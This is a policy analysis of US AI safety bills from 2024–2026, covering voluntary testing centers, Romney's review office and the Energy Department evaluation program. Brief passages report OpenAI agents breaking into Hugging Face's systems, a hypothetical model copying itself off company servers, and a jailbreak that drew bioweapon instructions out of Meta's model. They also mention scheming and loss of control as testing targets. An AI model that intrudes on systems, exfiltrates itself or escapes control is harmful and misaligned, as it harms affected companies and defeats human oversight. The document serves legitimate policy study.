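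These supporters had different long-term goals. A developer could get government advice on dangerous capabilities and help with common standards, without any new duty. An advocate of licensing could see the center as a way to build the expertise a later regulator would need. Dario Amodei's "rubber stamp" warning supports this view. The risk for advocates of licensing was that Congress would consider a voluntary center enough, and that the clause on shared information would still apply when someone tried to turn the center into a regulator.

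In October 2024 the Information Technology Industry Council and another endorser, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, organized a letter in which more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofit groups asked congressional leaders to authorize the institute before the end of the year. The presidential election was two weeks away, and it was unclear whether the next administration would keep the institute.

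By then a separate vote on either bill was unlikely, so supporters hoped to attach the text to legislation that Congress had to pass before January, especially the annual defense authorization act. This route avoids a fight for floor time, but the congressional leaders who negotiate the final text can leave out anything they do not want, and the defense act passed without authorizing the institute.

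Cantwell's committee formally reported S. 4178 on December 18, 2024, four and a half months after voting on it and the same day the Senate gave the defense act its final approval. The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* shows that the bill went onto the Senate calendar without a written report, the document in which a committee usually explains a bill. S. 3312 also went onto the calendar. The Congressional Budget Office finished its estimate for the House bill on December 18 as well, although the House committee had voted in September. All three bills expired about two weeks later, when the 118th Congress ended.

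### From safety institute to CAISI

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. The institute survived, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He did not need Congress's permission, a weakness in the institute's position that writing it into law would have addressed.

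CAISI kept much of the institute's practical work. Lutnick made it the main government contact for companies that want help with testing, and told it to make voluntary agreements with developers. It would lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess AI systems from rival countries and oppose what the department considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

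The new name dropped the word "safety", as the House bill had done in 2024. The Future of Life Institute had preferred the Senate's name because sharing a name with other countries' AI safety institutes would signal cooperation. Britain weakened that argument in February 2025, when it renamed its institute the AI Security Institute.

In the next Congress, members again proposed writing the institute into law, now under its new name. H.R. 8516, the *American Leadership in AI Act*, would establish CAISI by statute. Its opening clause, as reproduced by Bill Sponsor, is almost identical to the one in Obernolte's 2024 bill and still gives the center the job of evaluating the "safety of artificial intelligence systems". In the Senate, S. 3952 follows Cantwell's bill but replaces the institute with a center. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had cosponsored the 2024 bill, included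 the center in a much broader draft AI law released in March 2026.

None of these bills appears to have become law, so as of December 2026 CAISI still has no statute of its own. The administration still decides what it is called, what it does and whether it exists.

Two of the main sponsors have since proposed going beyond voluntary testing. In July 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Cantwell has released a framework that calls for independent audits before release, mandatory incident reporting and enforceable safety standards, according to National Law Review. NIST would develop the standards, although Cantwell's 2024 bill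 gave its director no new enforcement power.

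## The Romney bill of December 2024: a review office in the Commerce Department

On December 19, 2024, a day after the Senate Commerce Committee reported Cantwell's bill on voluntary testing, Mitt Romney introduced a much stronger one. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616; U.S. Senate, 2024) would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, with the power to forbid a company from releasing a frontier model. The AI Safety Institute would stay at NIST as an adviser, offering technical help to developers and the new office.

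Romney's cosponsors were Democrats Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, Republican Jerry Moran of Kansas, and independent Angus King of Maine. The bill grew out of an April 2024 framework that left the choice of agency open. With two weeks left in the Congress, it had almost no chance of passing. Romney called it a starting point for discussion with the incoming administration in a press release from Hassan's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

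### The hearing behind the bill

In the bill's findings, the sponsors cite a hearing that Hassan and Romney held on September 19, 2023, a week after Brad Smith testified on the licensing framework. Hassan chaired the Senate subcommittee on emerging threats, and Romney was its senior Republican. According to the transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Advanced Technology* (2023), Romney said he was more terrified by AI than hopeful about it.

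Romney worried that senators could not design the safeguards themselves. He said he understood about half of what the witnesses recommended, and he did not expect Congress to turn their advice into a detailed bill. He argued that a chief executive facing several unfamiliar threats would put one person in charge and let that person hire the experts. S. 5616 follows this approach by creating a post for one senior official, who would write most of the technical rules.

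Jeff Alstott, a former White House official working at the research organization RAND, supplied the legal argument. He thought existing agencies could handle most uses of AI, such as self-driving cars and medical tools. But no part of the government had clear authority over someone making or releasing an AI system that would predictably kill millions of people. Alstott wanted an agency that could examine such a system and block its release, much as the FAA approves a rocket launch only if the rocket points away from people's houses.

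Alstott's written testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations, security rules to prevent model theft, and identity checks on customers of large computing clusters. The bill contains a version of each. Alstott also wanted safety assessments before and periodically during training, but the bill requires an evaluation only before release.

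The witnesses disagreed about how much AI adds to the danger of biological weapons. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said such weapons had become easier to make. The American program in the Second World War employed about 4,000 people, including more than 500 highly trained scientists. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo completed many of the steps with a handful of trained people, although its biological attacks failed. Gene editing has become far cheaper since then.

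Dewey Murdick, the head of CSET, thought that the information needed to make a pathogen was already easy to get, and that screening orders for synthetic DNA was probably a higher priority. Alstott considered information the last barrier. Someone who knows how to build a nuclear bomb still needs fissile material, he said, but human cells do the manufacturing in a pandemic. RAND was running an experiment comparing how quickly teams with and without AI could design a biological weapon, but Alstott could not yet discuss the results. The bill would make a similar comparison part of the legal test for releasing a model.

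### Which models the bill covers

A model must meet three conditions to be a "covered frontier artificial intelligence model":

- training it takes more than 10^26 operations;
- it is broadly capable and general-purpose, or its developer designed it to produce outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities;
- users in the United States can access it.

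The bill also sets a threshold for data centers, 10^20 operations per second, which helps show how large 10^26 is. With every chip running constantly at its theoretical peak, a data center at that threshold would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Chips do not sustain that peak in practice. At an average of 40 percent of peak, the run would take about 29 days.

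Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, has estimated the training compute of many models. The last column below shows the result of the same division for five of them.

| Model | Estimated training compute (operations) | Above 10^26? | Days at the data-center threshold, at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | No | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | No | 4.4 |
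| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | No | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Probably | 17.4 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | 53.2 |

The sponsors described the bill as limited to models "yet to be developed", which was correct on these estimates until Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025. Grok-3 was the first model above 10^26 in the data for Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). GPT-4, which the Blumenthal–Hawley framework had used as its example, falls short of 10^26 by a factor of about five.

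It is harder to tell whether Claude Opus 4 reached the threshold. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations to train it, which could put it on either side. When Epoch AI has to infer compute from a model's test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Developers know how much compute they used, but outsiders often could not tell whether the bill covered a model near the threshold.

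A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI's median projection was about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range of about 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. It concluded that a regulator would have to either cope with many more models or raise the threshold.

Under S. 5616, the Secretary of Commerce would recommend changes to the threshold at least every two years, based on how capable models had become of posing the risks in the bill, but only Congress could make those changes, by passing another law. This would prevent the office from expanding its own reach, which matters to some of the senators whose votes a bill would need. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, said at the 2023 hearing that "bureaucratic flexibility" made the hair on the back of his neck stand up. But AI developers change their methods much faster than Congress usually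 changes a technical definition.

The threshold can also miss dangerous models. Specialized biology models count only if they take more than 10^26 operations to train. Epoch AI searched for publicly disclosed biology models above 10^25, a tenth of that, and found none, so the specialized-model part of the definition would have covered no known biology model. President Biden's 2023 executive order had used 10^26 for general models but a reporting threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Under S. 5616, the academic in Smith's example, whose small model could help create a pandemic virus, would have no duties.

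The condition about access for American users causes a different problem. The sponsors probably meant it to cover foreign developers with users in the United States and exclude other foreign developers. But nobody outside the company can use a model while it is still in training, so the definition, read literally, would not yet cover the model, and the duties meant for the training stage would not apply. The sponsors plainly meant those duties to start early, because elsewhere the bill counts anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" of a covered model as a developer.

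The pre-release review has the same difficulty, since an unreleased model is not yet accessible either. A court would probably read the condition to include models that a developer plans to offer to Americans, because otherwise the review could never happen. But unless a company's employees count as "users", the security standards might still not cover a model it intends to keep for its own use, though a thief might want that model just as much.

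### One model from training to release

Once the office was operating, an American company would not need permission to start training a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations.

During training, the company must follow two sets of standards. The first covers red-teaming and related techniques for reducing chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear (CBRN) and cyber risks. It could, for example, require developers to remove certain virology papers from the training data. The head of the office, a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary of Commerce with national security experience, would write this set with other agencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would be responsible for the second set, which protects the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. The company must report to the office on how it follows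 both sets.

Before releasing a model, the company runs an evaluation. The sponsors called it a "take-home test" because the office designs it, but the company runs it itself and sends back the results. The test is limited to CBRN and cyber risks. It must measure whether the model increases these risks above a baseline, which the bill defines as a person's ability to create such a threat without access to a covered frontier model.

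For example, two of 40 people with some laboratory training might succeed in planning the production of a dangerous pathogen without the model, while 10 of a similar group of 40 succeed with it. The model would then have raised the success rate from 5 percent to 25 percent. If nine people had succeeded without it, the same 10 successes would show almost no added risk. If Alstott is right about biological weapons, the result should be something like the first, and if Murdick is right, something like the second.

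The bill leaves the office to decide who the "person" is, and the choice could determine the result because a beginner has more to gain from a model than a virologist does. The bill also sets no minimum increase that counts as dangerous.

The baseline is what people could do without covered models but with access to smaller ones. As smaller models improve, the baseline rises, so a new frontier model might show little added risk even though attacks had become easier overall. The baseline also leaves out rivals' covered models that are already on sale. If one of them gives the same dangerous help as a new model, the office could ban the new model without making anyone much safer.

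After the evaluation, the office uses a standard scoring guide to judge whether the company's safeguards are sufficient. A model capable of giving instructions for making a nerve agent could pass if its safeguards reliably prevented it from doing so, but that reliability is hard to show. Hassan told the 2023 hearing that a researcher's team had obtained instructions for a biological weapon from Meta's AI system with $800 and a few hours of work. The bill treats the release of an open-source model as deployment, so its developer would face the same test. The test would be harder to pass if the office asked whether users could remove the safeguards.

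The company then sends the office a written notice with its results. The Under Secretary may choose to open a review, may demand any additional materials they consider necessary for it, and must finish it within 90 days of accepting the notice. The bill sets no deadline for accepting the notice, so an overloaded office could delay the start of the 90 days.

If the review finds that the model "poses insufficiently mitigated" CBRN or cyber risks to national security, the Under Secretary may forbid its release. The office must tell the company the decision within five days of finishing the review and explain it. The bill does not require the Under Secretary to weigh the model's benefits against its risks, a comparison on which Marcus's May 2023 proposal depended.

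The company can fix the model and request another review, which the office must grant, prioritize and finish within 90 days. The company can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has 90 days to confirm or change the decision. Under these deadlines, a first review and an immediate second one could take 190 days, including five days for each notice. An appeal after that would bring the total to 280 days. The bill does not specify whether the appeal and the second review can run at the same time.

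### A veto instead of a license

S. 5616 gives the office a veto over a model's release instead of requiring the company to get a license. A company that has followed the standards, run the evaluation and sent its notice can lawfully release the model unless the office forbids it.

In their summary, the sponsors promise a "presumption of approval", but the bill has no clause by that name and no rule on who bears the burden of proof. It does allow a company to release a model if the office takes no action, which provides part of what the phrase suggests. In a dispute over a model, however, the company could not cite any provision requiring the office to favor approval.

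The bill also has no explicit waiting period. A company could release a model the day after sending its notice, while the office still had 90 days to decide. If a ban followed, a company that runs the model on its own computers would probably have to shut off access, because providing access counts as deployment. The ban would not affect copies of the weights that people had already downloaded. The Secretary of Commerce could fix this with a regulation, such as one requiring notice 90 days before release, because the bill allows the Secretary to set timelines for the evaluation and the notice.

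The sponsors compared the review to that of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that examines foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. Buyers often wait for CFIUS to clear a deal because the government can order them to undo it later. A company with a hosted model might wait for the new office for the same reason, but the comparison fails for a model that anyone can download, because its release cannot be undone.

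The office would also apparently have no power to ban a model that a company released without notice. It could impose a ban only after a review, and a first review would begin only after the office received a notice. The Attorney General could ask a federal court to enforce the duty to test and notify, and the Under Secretary would have to fine the company.

Those fines can reach $1 million a day and apply to any failure to comply with the bill or its regulations. The criminal penalty, up to 10 years in prison, applies only to people who knowingly release a model after the office has banned it. Executives would probably take the threat of prison more seriously than a fine their company pays.

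The office has little power after the review period. If researchers found a dangerous capability six months after release, the office would have no clear way under the bill to reopen the case. The duty to evaluate might apply again when the company updates the model, because the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who fine-tunes a covered model (trains it further for a particular purpose). But the bill does not specify how large a change requires a new evaluation, so a small company adapting someone else's open model could face the same duties as the company that trained it.

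There is still no agreement on whether the government should have a veto. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 calling for developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The same month, Anthropic proposed testing under which the government could block a release or reverse it afterward. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's plan, in which the evaluator cannot block a release. Anthropic's proposal would go further than S. 5616 by explicitly giving the government power over models already in use.

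### Chips, cloud services and data centers

S. 5616 would also place duties on companies that supply computing power. The owner of a data center with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second would have to report the center's location and the owner's name, but not what anyone trains there.

Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 operations per second in a common number format, so a data center would need around 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. Alstott had suggested reporting for clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips. The bill does not specify a number format, although the same chip can perform about twice as many operations per second with less precise numbers.

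Sellers of advanced chips and providers of cloud computing would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and record each customer's name, internet address where applicable, place of use, and ultimate owners. They would also have to identify and report customers who might threaten national security. The aim is to stop a foreign government or terrorist group from buying or renting the means to train a dangerous model.

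Alstott had wanted checks on anyone doing a very large computation. The bill instead bases the checks on whether the customer is a U.S. person and sets no minimum size, so a student in Lisbon who rents a small server would have to go through them unless the Under Secretary wrote an exemption. The bill counts any company organized under American law as a U.S. person, so a foreign buyer could set up a company in Delaware and rent enough computing power for a frontier model without triggering the checks.

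### The arguments over the bill

The sponsors presented the bill as a national security measure that would also protect American leadership in AI. King wanted the United States to stay ahead of new threats while moving "carefully, warily, and thoughtfully" into an AI future. Moran stressed that the sponsors had taken advice from the technology industry. They wrote in the bill that new requirements should not keep new companies out of the market. The high compute threshold serves that aim, at least until training at that scale becomes common.

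In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), Jason Green-Lowe, the director of the Center for AI Policy, claimed that the bill "buys us a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation" and praised its review deadline and penalties. The burden would probably be small for a model that the office chose not to review. A company that waited the full 90 days could lose a good part of its lead over a competitor, and one that had to repeat the evaluation for every update might lose more.

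Under the bill, the office could require tests only for CBRN and cyber risks, although it would also study unforeseen dangers and report on them to Congress every two years. *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, written by MacKenzie for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, overstates the bill's reach by describing it as protection against both misuse and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend).

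Opponents of AI regulation dislike the general approach. In testimony to a House committee, Thierer (2025) complained that many of the more than 1,000 AI-related bills introduced that year took a "top-down, bureaucratic approach" and would make American policy more like Europe's. S. 5616 had already expired, but it too would have created a new bureaucracy. Reason (2025) reported that Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation called the 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The description also suits S. 5616 well, because the bill would have explicitly allowed a federal official to forbid a release.

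Supporters can reply that the veto would affect few companies, have a deadline and apply only to a short list of extreme risks. A government without such a law may also act more harshly in an emergency. The Institute for Law & AI criticized a 2026 decision against an AI company, arguing that a surprised government had used powers designed for other purposes and denied the company due process. Under S. 5616, a company would at least get an explanation, a second review and an appeal.

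Companies would run the test themselves, but the office would write it and could judge the results. It could also demand more material, perhaps including access to the model. A company would still choose how hard its staff try to get dangerous answers from the model, and a weak attempt can make a model look safe. Nuclear secrecy would also limit what the office could put in a test it sends to a private company, and the bill does not provide for the government to run the classified part itself.

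The office would also need to become competent quickly. The Secretary would have 180 days to establish it, and the evaluation, the red-teaming standards, the rules on customer checks and the main regulations would all be due a year after the bill became law. If the office opened on the last permitted day, its staff would have about six months to write all of these, possibly before the Senate had confirmed their leader. Alstott, like Amodei, had warned senators that the science of testing was immature.

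The bill authorizes $50 million, five times as much as the House bill for a voluntary testing center, but doesn't specify how many years the money should last. It lets the Under Secretary hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules. Eight agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, would each lend at least one employee for at least a year.

Borrowed staff may not have the right skills. Allen recalled that the Defense Department's AI center, where he used to work, had been allowed 100 employees but received military personnel who did not necessarily know anything about AI. To prevent this, the bill requires technical expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. Murdick advised starting a new organization with modest funding and a simple mission, then expanding it in stages as it learned. The bill's narrow list of risks and its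 $50 million fit the first part of that advice. But the bill contains no plan for later funding, even though Epoch AI's projections imply that the number of models to review would grow several times over by 2030.

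## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025: mandatory testing at the Energy Department

S. 5616 expired in January 2025, the same month Romney left the Senate. On September 29, 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Unlike their licensing framework of two years earlier, S. 2938 was a full legal text. It dropped the license and would instead require developers of the largest models to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy.

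The bill's political timing was poor. In July the Trump administration had published an AI Action Plan that put innovation and removing barriers ahead of safety, as FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* noted.

### What developers would have to do

S. 2938 covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. Romney's bill used the same threshold but also set conditions about a model's capabilities and its American users. S. 2938 has no such conditions, so it would cover a weather-forecasting model trained with that much computation as well as a chatbot.

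A covered developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. This includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run, so the duties begin before the model is finished. They also apply to a company that substantially modifies someone else's model, though the bill does not define "substantially."

A developer must participate in the program and, on request, give the Secretary of Energy the material the program needs. The bill's examples are the system's code, training data and weights, detailed information about its training and design, and its "interface engine" (probably a mistake for "inference engine", the software that runs a trained model).

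With the weights, the department could run its own tests, including classified ones, whereas S. 5616 would have left testing to the company. But the government would then hold a copy of the company's most valuable property.

Nobody may deploy a covered system without meeting both duties. As in Romney's bill, deployment includes open-source release but not use inside the company. The ban would probably also apply to models already on sale when the bill became law, since a company that lets customers use a model is still providing access to it.

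The fine is at least $1 million for each day of a violation, whereas $1 million a day was the maximum in Romney's bill.

### Taking part without having to pass

A developer may release its model if the developer is "in compliance with subsection (a)", which requires only that it participate and hand over material. The bill sets no safety standard for the model.

If the department's testers got a new model to plan a workable attack on a city's water system, the department would have to describe the risk to the developer in a formal report and would probably recommend safeguards. The developer could ignore the report and release the model the next day without paying a fine. The bill doesn't let the Secretary forbid the release, order changes or take the model off the market.

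The bill requires the developer to comply but contains no standard for the product to meet. Some early descriptions were misleading on this point. FedScoop reported that the program would block a system until its developer had shown that the product complied. MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, more accurately wrote that developers could not deploy new models until they complied with the department's requirements, but readers could still think that the department may set safety requirements for a model.

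The bill leaves unclear whether testing must finish before release. It does not define "participate", and the program's first task is only to "offer" testing. A developer that has answered every request could claim to be participating and release its model while testing continues. The department could reply that a developer has not participated until the tests are done.

The power to request material would give the department some leverage, because a developer that left a request unanswered could not lawfully release its model. Repeated requests could delay a release for weeks, but not indefinitely. The bill covers only material "necessary to carry out the program", and a company could argue in court that a request was only meant to stall.

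Dean Ball's description of the bill as a "veto point" is exaggerated, because the Energy Secretary could delay a release but could not forbid it on the grounds that the model was dangerous.

There is a reasonable case for testing without a pass mark. Amodei and Alstott had warned that the science of testing was immature, and a pass mark based on poor tests would block some harmless models and approve some dangerous ones. The sponsors wrote that they wanted regulatory decisions to rest on "empirical testing", which means collecting results first. However, a release can still go ahead even if a reliable test finds a grave danger.

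Later proposals have tried to close this gap. In November 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. The bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could deploy it anyway if the government missed its deadline.

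Anthropic, which S. 2938 would regulate, has proposed giving the government more power over releases than the bill does. In October 2026 the company circulated a draft law that would let the government block a model when it posed an imminent risk of disaster, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The government would need a judge's approval, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

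### The program's eight tasks

The Energy Department would have 90 days after the bill became law to open the program, which would have to:

1. offer standardized, classified tests that collect data on how likely each system is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident";
2. attack the models at least as cleverly as real adversaries would, including by jailbreaking them (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules);
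3. arrange classified assessments by independent outsiders and "blind" evaluations, as far as feasible;
4. give each participant a formal report on the risks evaluated and the safety measures;
5. recommend ways to contain a dangerous system, along with emergency plans and other precautions;
6. supply evidence for standards, guidelines and possible regulations;
7. help Congress judge whether AI systems could become superintelligent, escape human control or threaten humanity's existence;
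8. propose options for government oversight, including nationalization, in case artificial superintelligence seems likely.

The first four tasks involve examining particular models. The others mostly produce advice, and nobody has to follow it.

Under the Act, an adverse AI incident can involve loss of control, scheming, weaponization by an adversary, a threat to critical infrastructure, or "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". This last kind of harm is hard to test for in a laboratory. For example, testers can find out whether a model does a bookkeeper's work well, but whether bookkeepers then lose their jobs depends on the model's price, how many firms buy it and what other models are available. A standardized test of one model can't measure any of those factors.

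The economic clause may have been useful politically. The press release from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), opens by describing a program about national security, civil liberties and labor protections. These concerns are much easier to explain to voters than scheming by AI systems, but work on them would take staff time from the security tests.

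### The plan for permanent oversight

The Secretary would have 360 days from enactment to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight. If the program opened on the last permitted day, its staff would have 270 days to test models and write the recommendation.

The plan would have to summarize the test results and propose automated, continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. It would also have to suggest how to adapt the rules as developers get the same capabilities from less computing power, and whether Congress should provide more money, a new office or a new agency. The Secretary would update the plan at least once a year. The program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

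The Energy Secretary may propose a new definition of an advanced AI system, perhaps one based on capabilities, to change which models the program covers. The new definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, which, like a bill, must pass both chambers and normally needs the president's signature. The Secretary would not have to propose any changes, whereas Romney's bill would have required the Commerce Secretary to recommend them every two years.

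A developer that used a more efficient method to build a model as dangerous as those the bill covers, but with only 9 × 10^25 operations, would therefore have no duties until Congress changed the law. The sponsors recognized this problem and asked for a plan to deal with it, but their threshold would still leave such models out in the meantime.

### The nationalization clause

The eighth task has attracted the most alarm. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) claims that the department "would be allowed to nationalize the technology" if it decided that adverse scenarios were probable enough. Nationalization would mean government ownership of the technology or the companies that build it.

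The bill tells the department to "develop proposed options", including potential nationalization, for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence. The department could describe how a government takeover might work, but Congress would have to pass another law before anyone could carry one out under this program. Reason also argues that fewer people will push the technology forward if the government can take any company whose product is too good. A study gives the government no such right, though it might still make investors nervous, and officials could be tempted to use a ready-made plan in a crisis.

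The clause could also apply earlier than the word "superintelligence" suggests. The bill's definition covers AI that can work autonomously for long periods toward broad goals, match or exceed human performance "across most domains or tasks", and potentially change its own functions in ways that could get around human control. A system that only matched people at most tasks could qualify. By contrast, an endorsement in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, describes superintelligence as AI that "drastically" exceeds human abilities along every dimension.

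Blackburn's draft AI law of March 2026 includes an Energy Department program with the same name as the one in S. 2938. The draft's nationalization study also drew criticism. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) lists it among provisions that "appear aimed at undermining American technological leadership irreparably". The paper at least correctly describes the clause as a study. But if superintelligence did seem close, a government that had never considered its options would probably make worse decisions, including about whether to leave the companies alone.

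### Money, fines and stolen weights

S. 2938 authorizes no money, so the Energy Department would have to pay for the program's staff and computers from its existing budget or wait for an appropriation. The 90-day deadline would apply either way. Epoch AI expected the number of models above the threshold to grow quickly, and red teams as skilled as "sophisticated malicious actors" are expensive.

The bill's only sentence on fines states that a violator "shall be fined". It doesn't specify who decides whether there has been a violation, whether the company gets a hearing first, or where it can appeal, and it is unclear whether the fine is civil or criminal. Romney's bill at least named the officials who would enforce it. Under S. 2938, a company accused of withholding a few documents would have a strong incentive to litigate these questions, and the first case could take years.

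The bill also gives no separate start date for developers' duties. Read literally, it would require developers to participate from the day of enactment in a program that might not open for another three months. A court would probably excuse a developer for not participating before the program opened, but one more sentence in the bill would have removed the doubt.

The lack of rules for protecting model weights is more serious. The department could hold copies of every leading American model, which would make it an attractive target for foreign spies. The bill makes the testing classified but sets no security standard for the weights. It does not limit which officials or contractors may use them, or require the department to delete its copies after testing. The Energy Department has long experience with nuclear secrets and might protect the weights well, but the bill lets the department decide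 how to do so.

Patrick Coyle, who blogs about chemical plant security, similarly objected in *Review* (2025) that nothing in the bill stops the department from sharing the information it collects or releasing it under the Freedom of Information Act. His worry about release is probably overstated, because that act already exempts trade secrets and classified material. His concern about sharing is stronger, since another agency could presumably obtain a company's test results and use them to build a case against it. The House bill of 2024, by contrast, would have barred every regulator from using information that companies shared.

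### What happened to licensing

The sponsors' two proposals differ in more than the license.

| | Framework of 2023 | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|
| Body in charge | A new independent body | Department of Energy |
| Models covered | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses | Any model above 10^26 operations |
| Main duty | Register or get a license, and run four safety programs | Take part in testing, and hand over material on request |
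| Penalty | None stated | At least $1 million a day |
| Incident reports | A condition of the license | Not required |
| Public database of models | Yes | No |
| Lawsuits by people harmed | Yes | No |

The bill keeps licensing only as an item in the plan for Congress. Read literally, it orders the Secretary to recommend "licensing requirements", although if the tests gave no reason for them, the Secretary could presumably say so. Either way, Congress would decide whether to require licenses.

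Neither S. 2938 nor the license proposed in the 2023 framework required a model to pass a safety test, so the bill is a smaller retreat than it appears. It sets a clear threshold and a penalty and gives the government access to model weights, none of which the framework did. Under the bill, the government would probably have learned more about the models but had less control over the companies.

It is harder to defend dropping incident reporting, which all three witnesses in July 2023 had supported. S. 2938 defines an adverse AI incident at length, but uses the term only to specify what testers should look for. If a model copied itself off a company's computers, the company would have to tell the department only if the department asked.

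The public would learn little from the program. The tests would be classified, the formal reports would go to the developers, the plan would go to Congress, and the bill requires no public report. Blumenthal nevertheless said that the program would provide "the public with the information necessary to benefit from AI promises", FedScoop reported.

### Support, and the charge of hidden regulation

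Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had also backed the 2024 bills, supported S. 2938 immediately. Its president, Brad Carson, said that Congress had spent much of the past year debating whether to get rid of AI rules, and he welcomed a bipartisan attempt to create some. He argued that if AI companies are right that their systems could surpass human intelligence, Congress has to take oversight seriously. A company that tells investors it is building such a system can't easily tell senators that nobody needs to inspect it. Carson also credited the bill with creating "guardrails", but that term overstates what the bill does, since it doesn't require any model to meet a safety standard.

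Coyle conceded that the bill gives the department no power of regulatory oversight, but objected that compulsory disclosure backed by fines amounts to "a de facto regulatory scheme". He was certain that it would grow into active regulation, partly because the bill does not prohibit this.

He is right that a duty backed by a million-dollar fine is regulation in the ordinary sense, and the sponsors clearly hoped that more would follow. But an agency does not gain a power just because no law prohibits it. The department would need another statute to set safety standards or license models, and the testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

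### The letter of September 2026

The Senate referred S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee, which had taken no action on it by the middle of 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Hawley is not a member of the committee, and only one of its 28 members had cosponsored the bill. That member was presumably Blackburn, since the only cosponsor besides Blumenthal was a Republican from Tennessee.

In July 2026, during a series of attacks by AI agents, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on S. 2938. They argued that the attacks had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote.

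The Hugging Face attack supports the senators' case for government testing more than their ban on release. OpenAI attributed the activity mainly to an internal research model, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The ban would have had no effect because the model was not on the market. The department might have found the danger by testing the model earlier, but only if the model's training had exceeded 10^26 operations and the model counted as "for use in" commerce. The bill leaves unclear whether a model built for internal research meets that second condition.

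House Speaker Mike Johnson, who received the letter, had signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, who also received it, was already negotiating a different bill with Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. Cruz chaired the committee where S. 2938 was pending.

The senators' bill would let the Commerce Secretary require developers to prove they are taking reasonable precautions, and send government auditors to test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The negotiators were also discussing a power to block unsafe models, with a role for the federal courts. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the draft would override state AI laws, which S. 2938 would leave in place.

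### Hawley's turn to liability

Two weeks after the letter, Hawley promoted a different remedy. At a September 30 subcommittee hearing he chaired on attacks by AI agents, he argued that an agent is a product whose maker should pay for the harm it does. Blumenthal used the hearing to urge support for S. 2938, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

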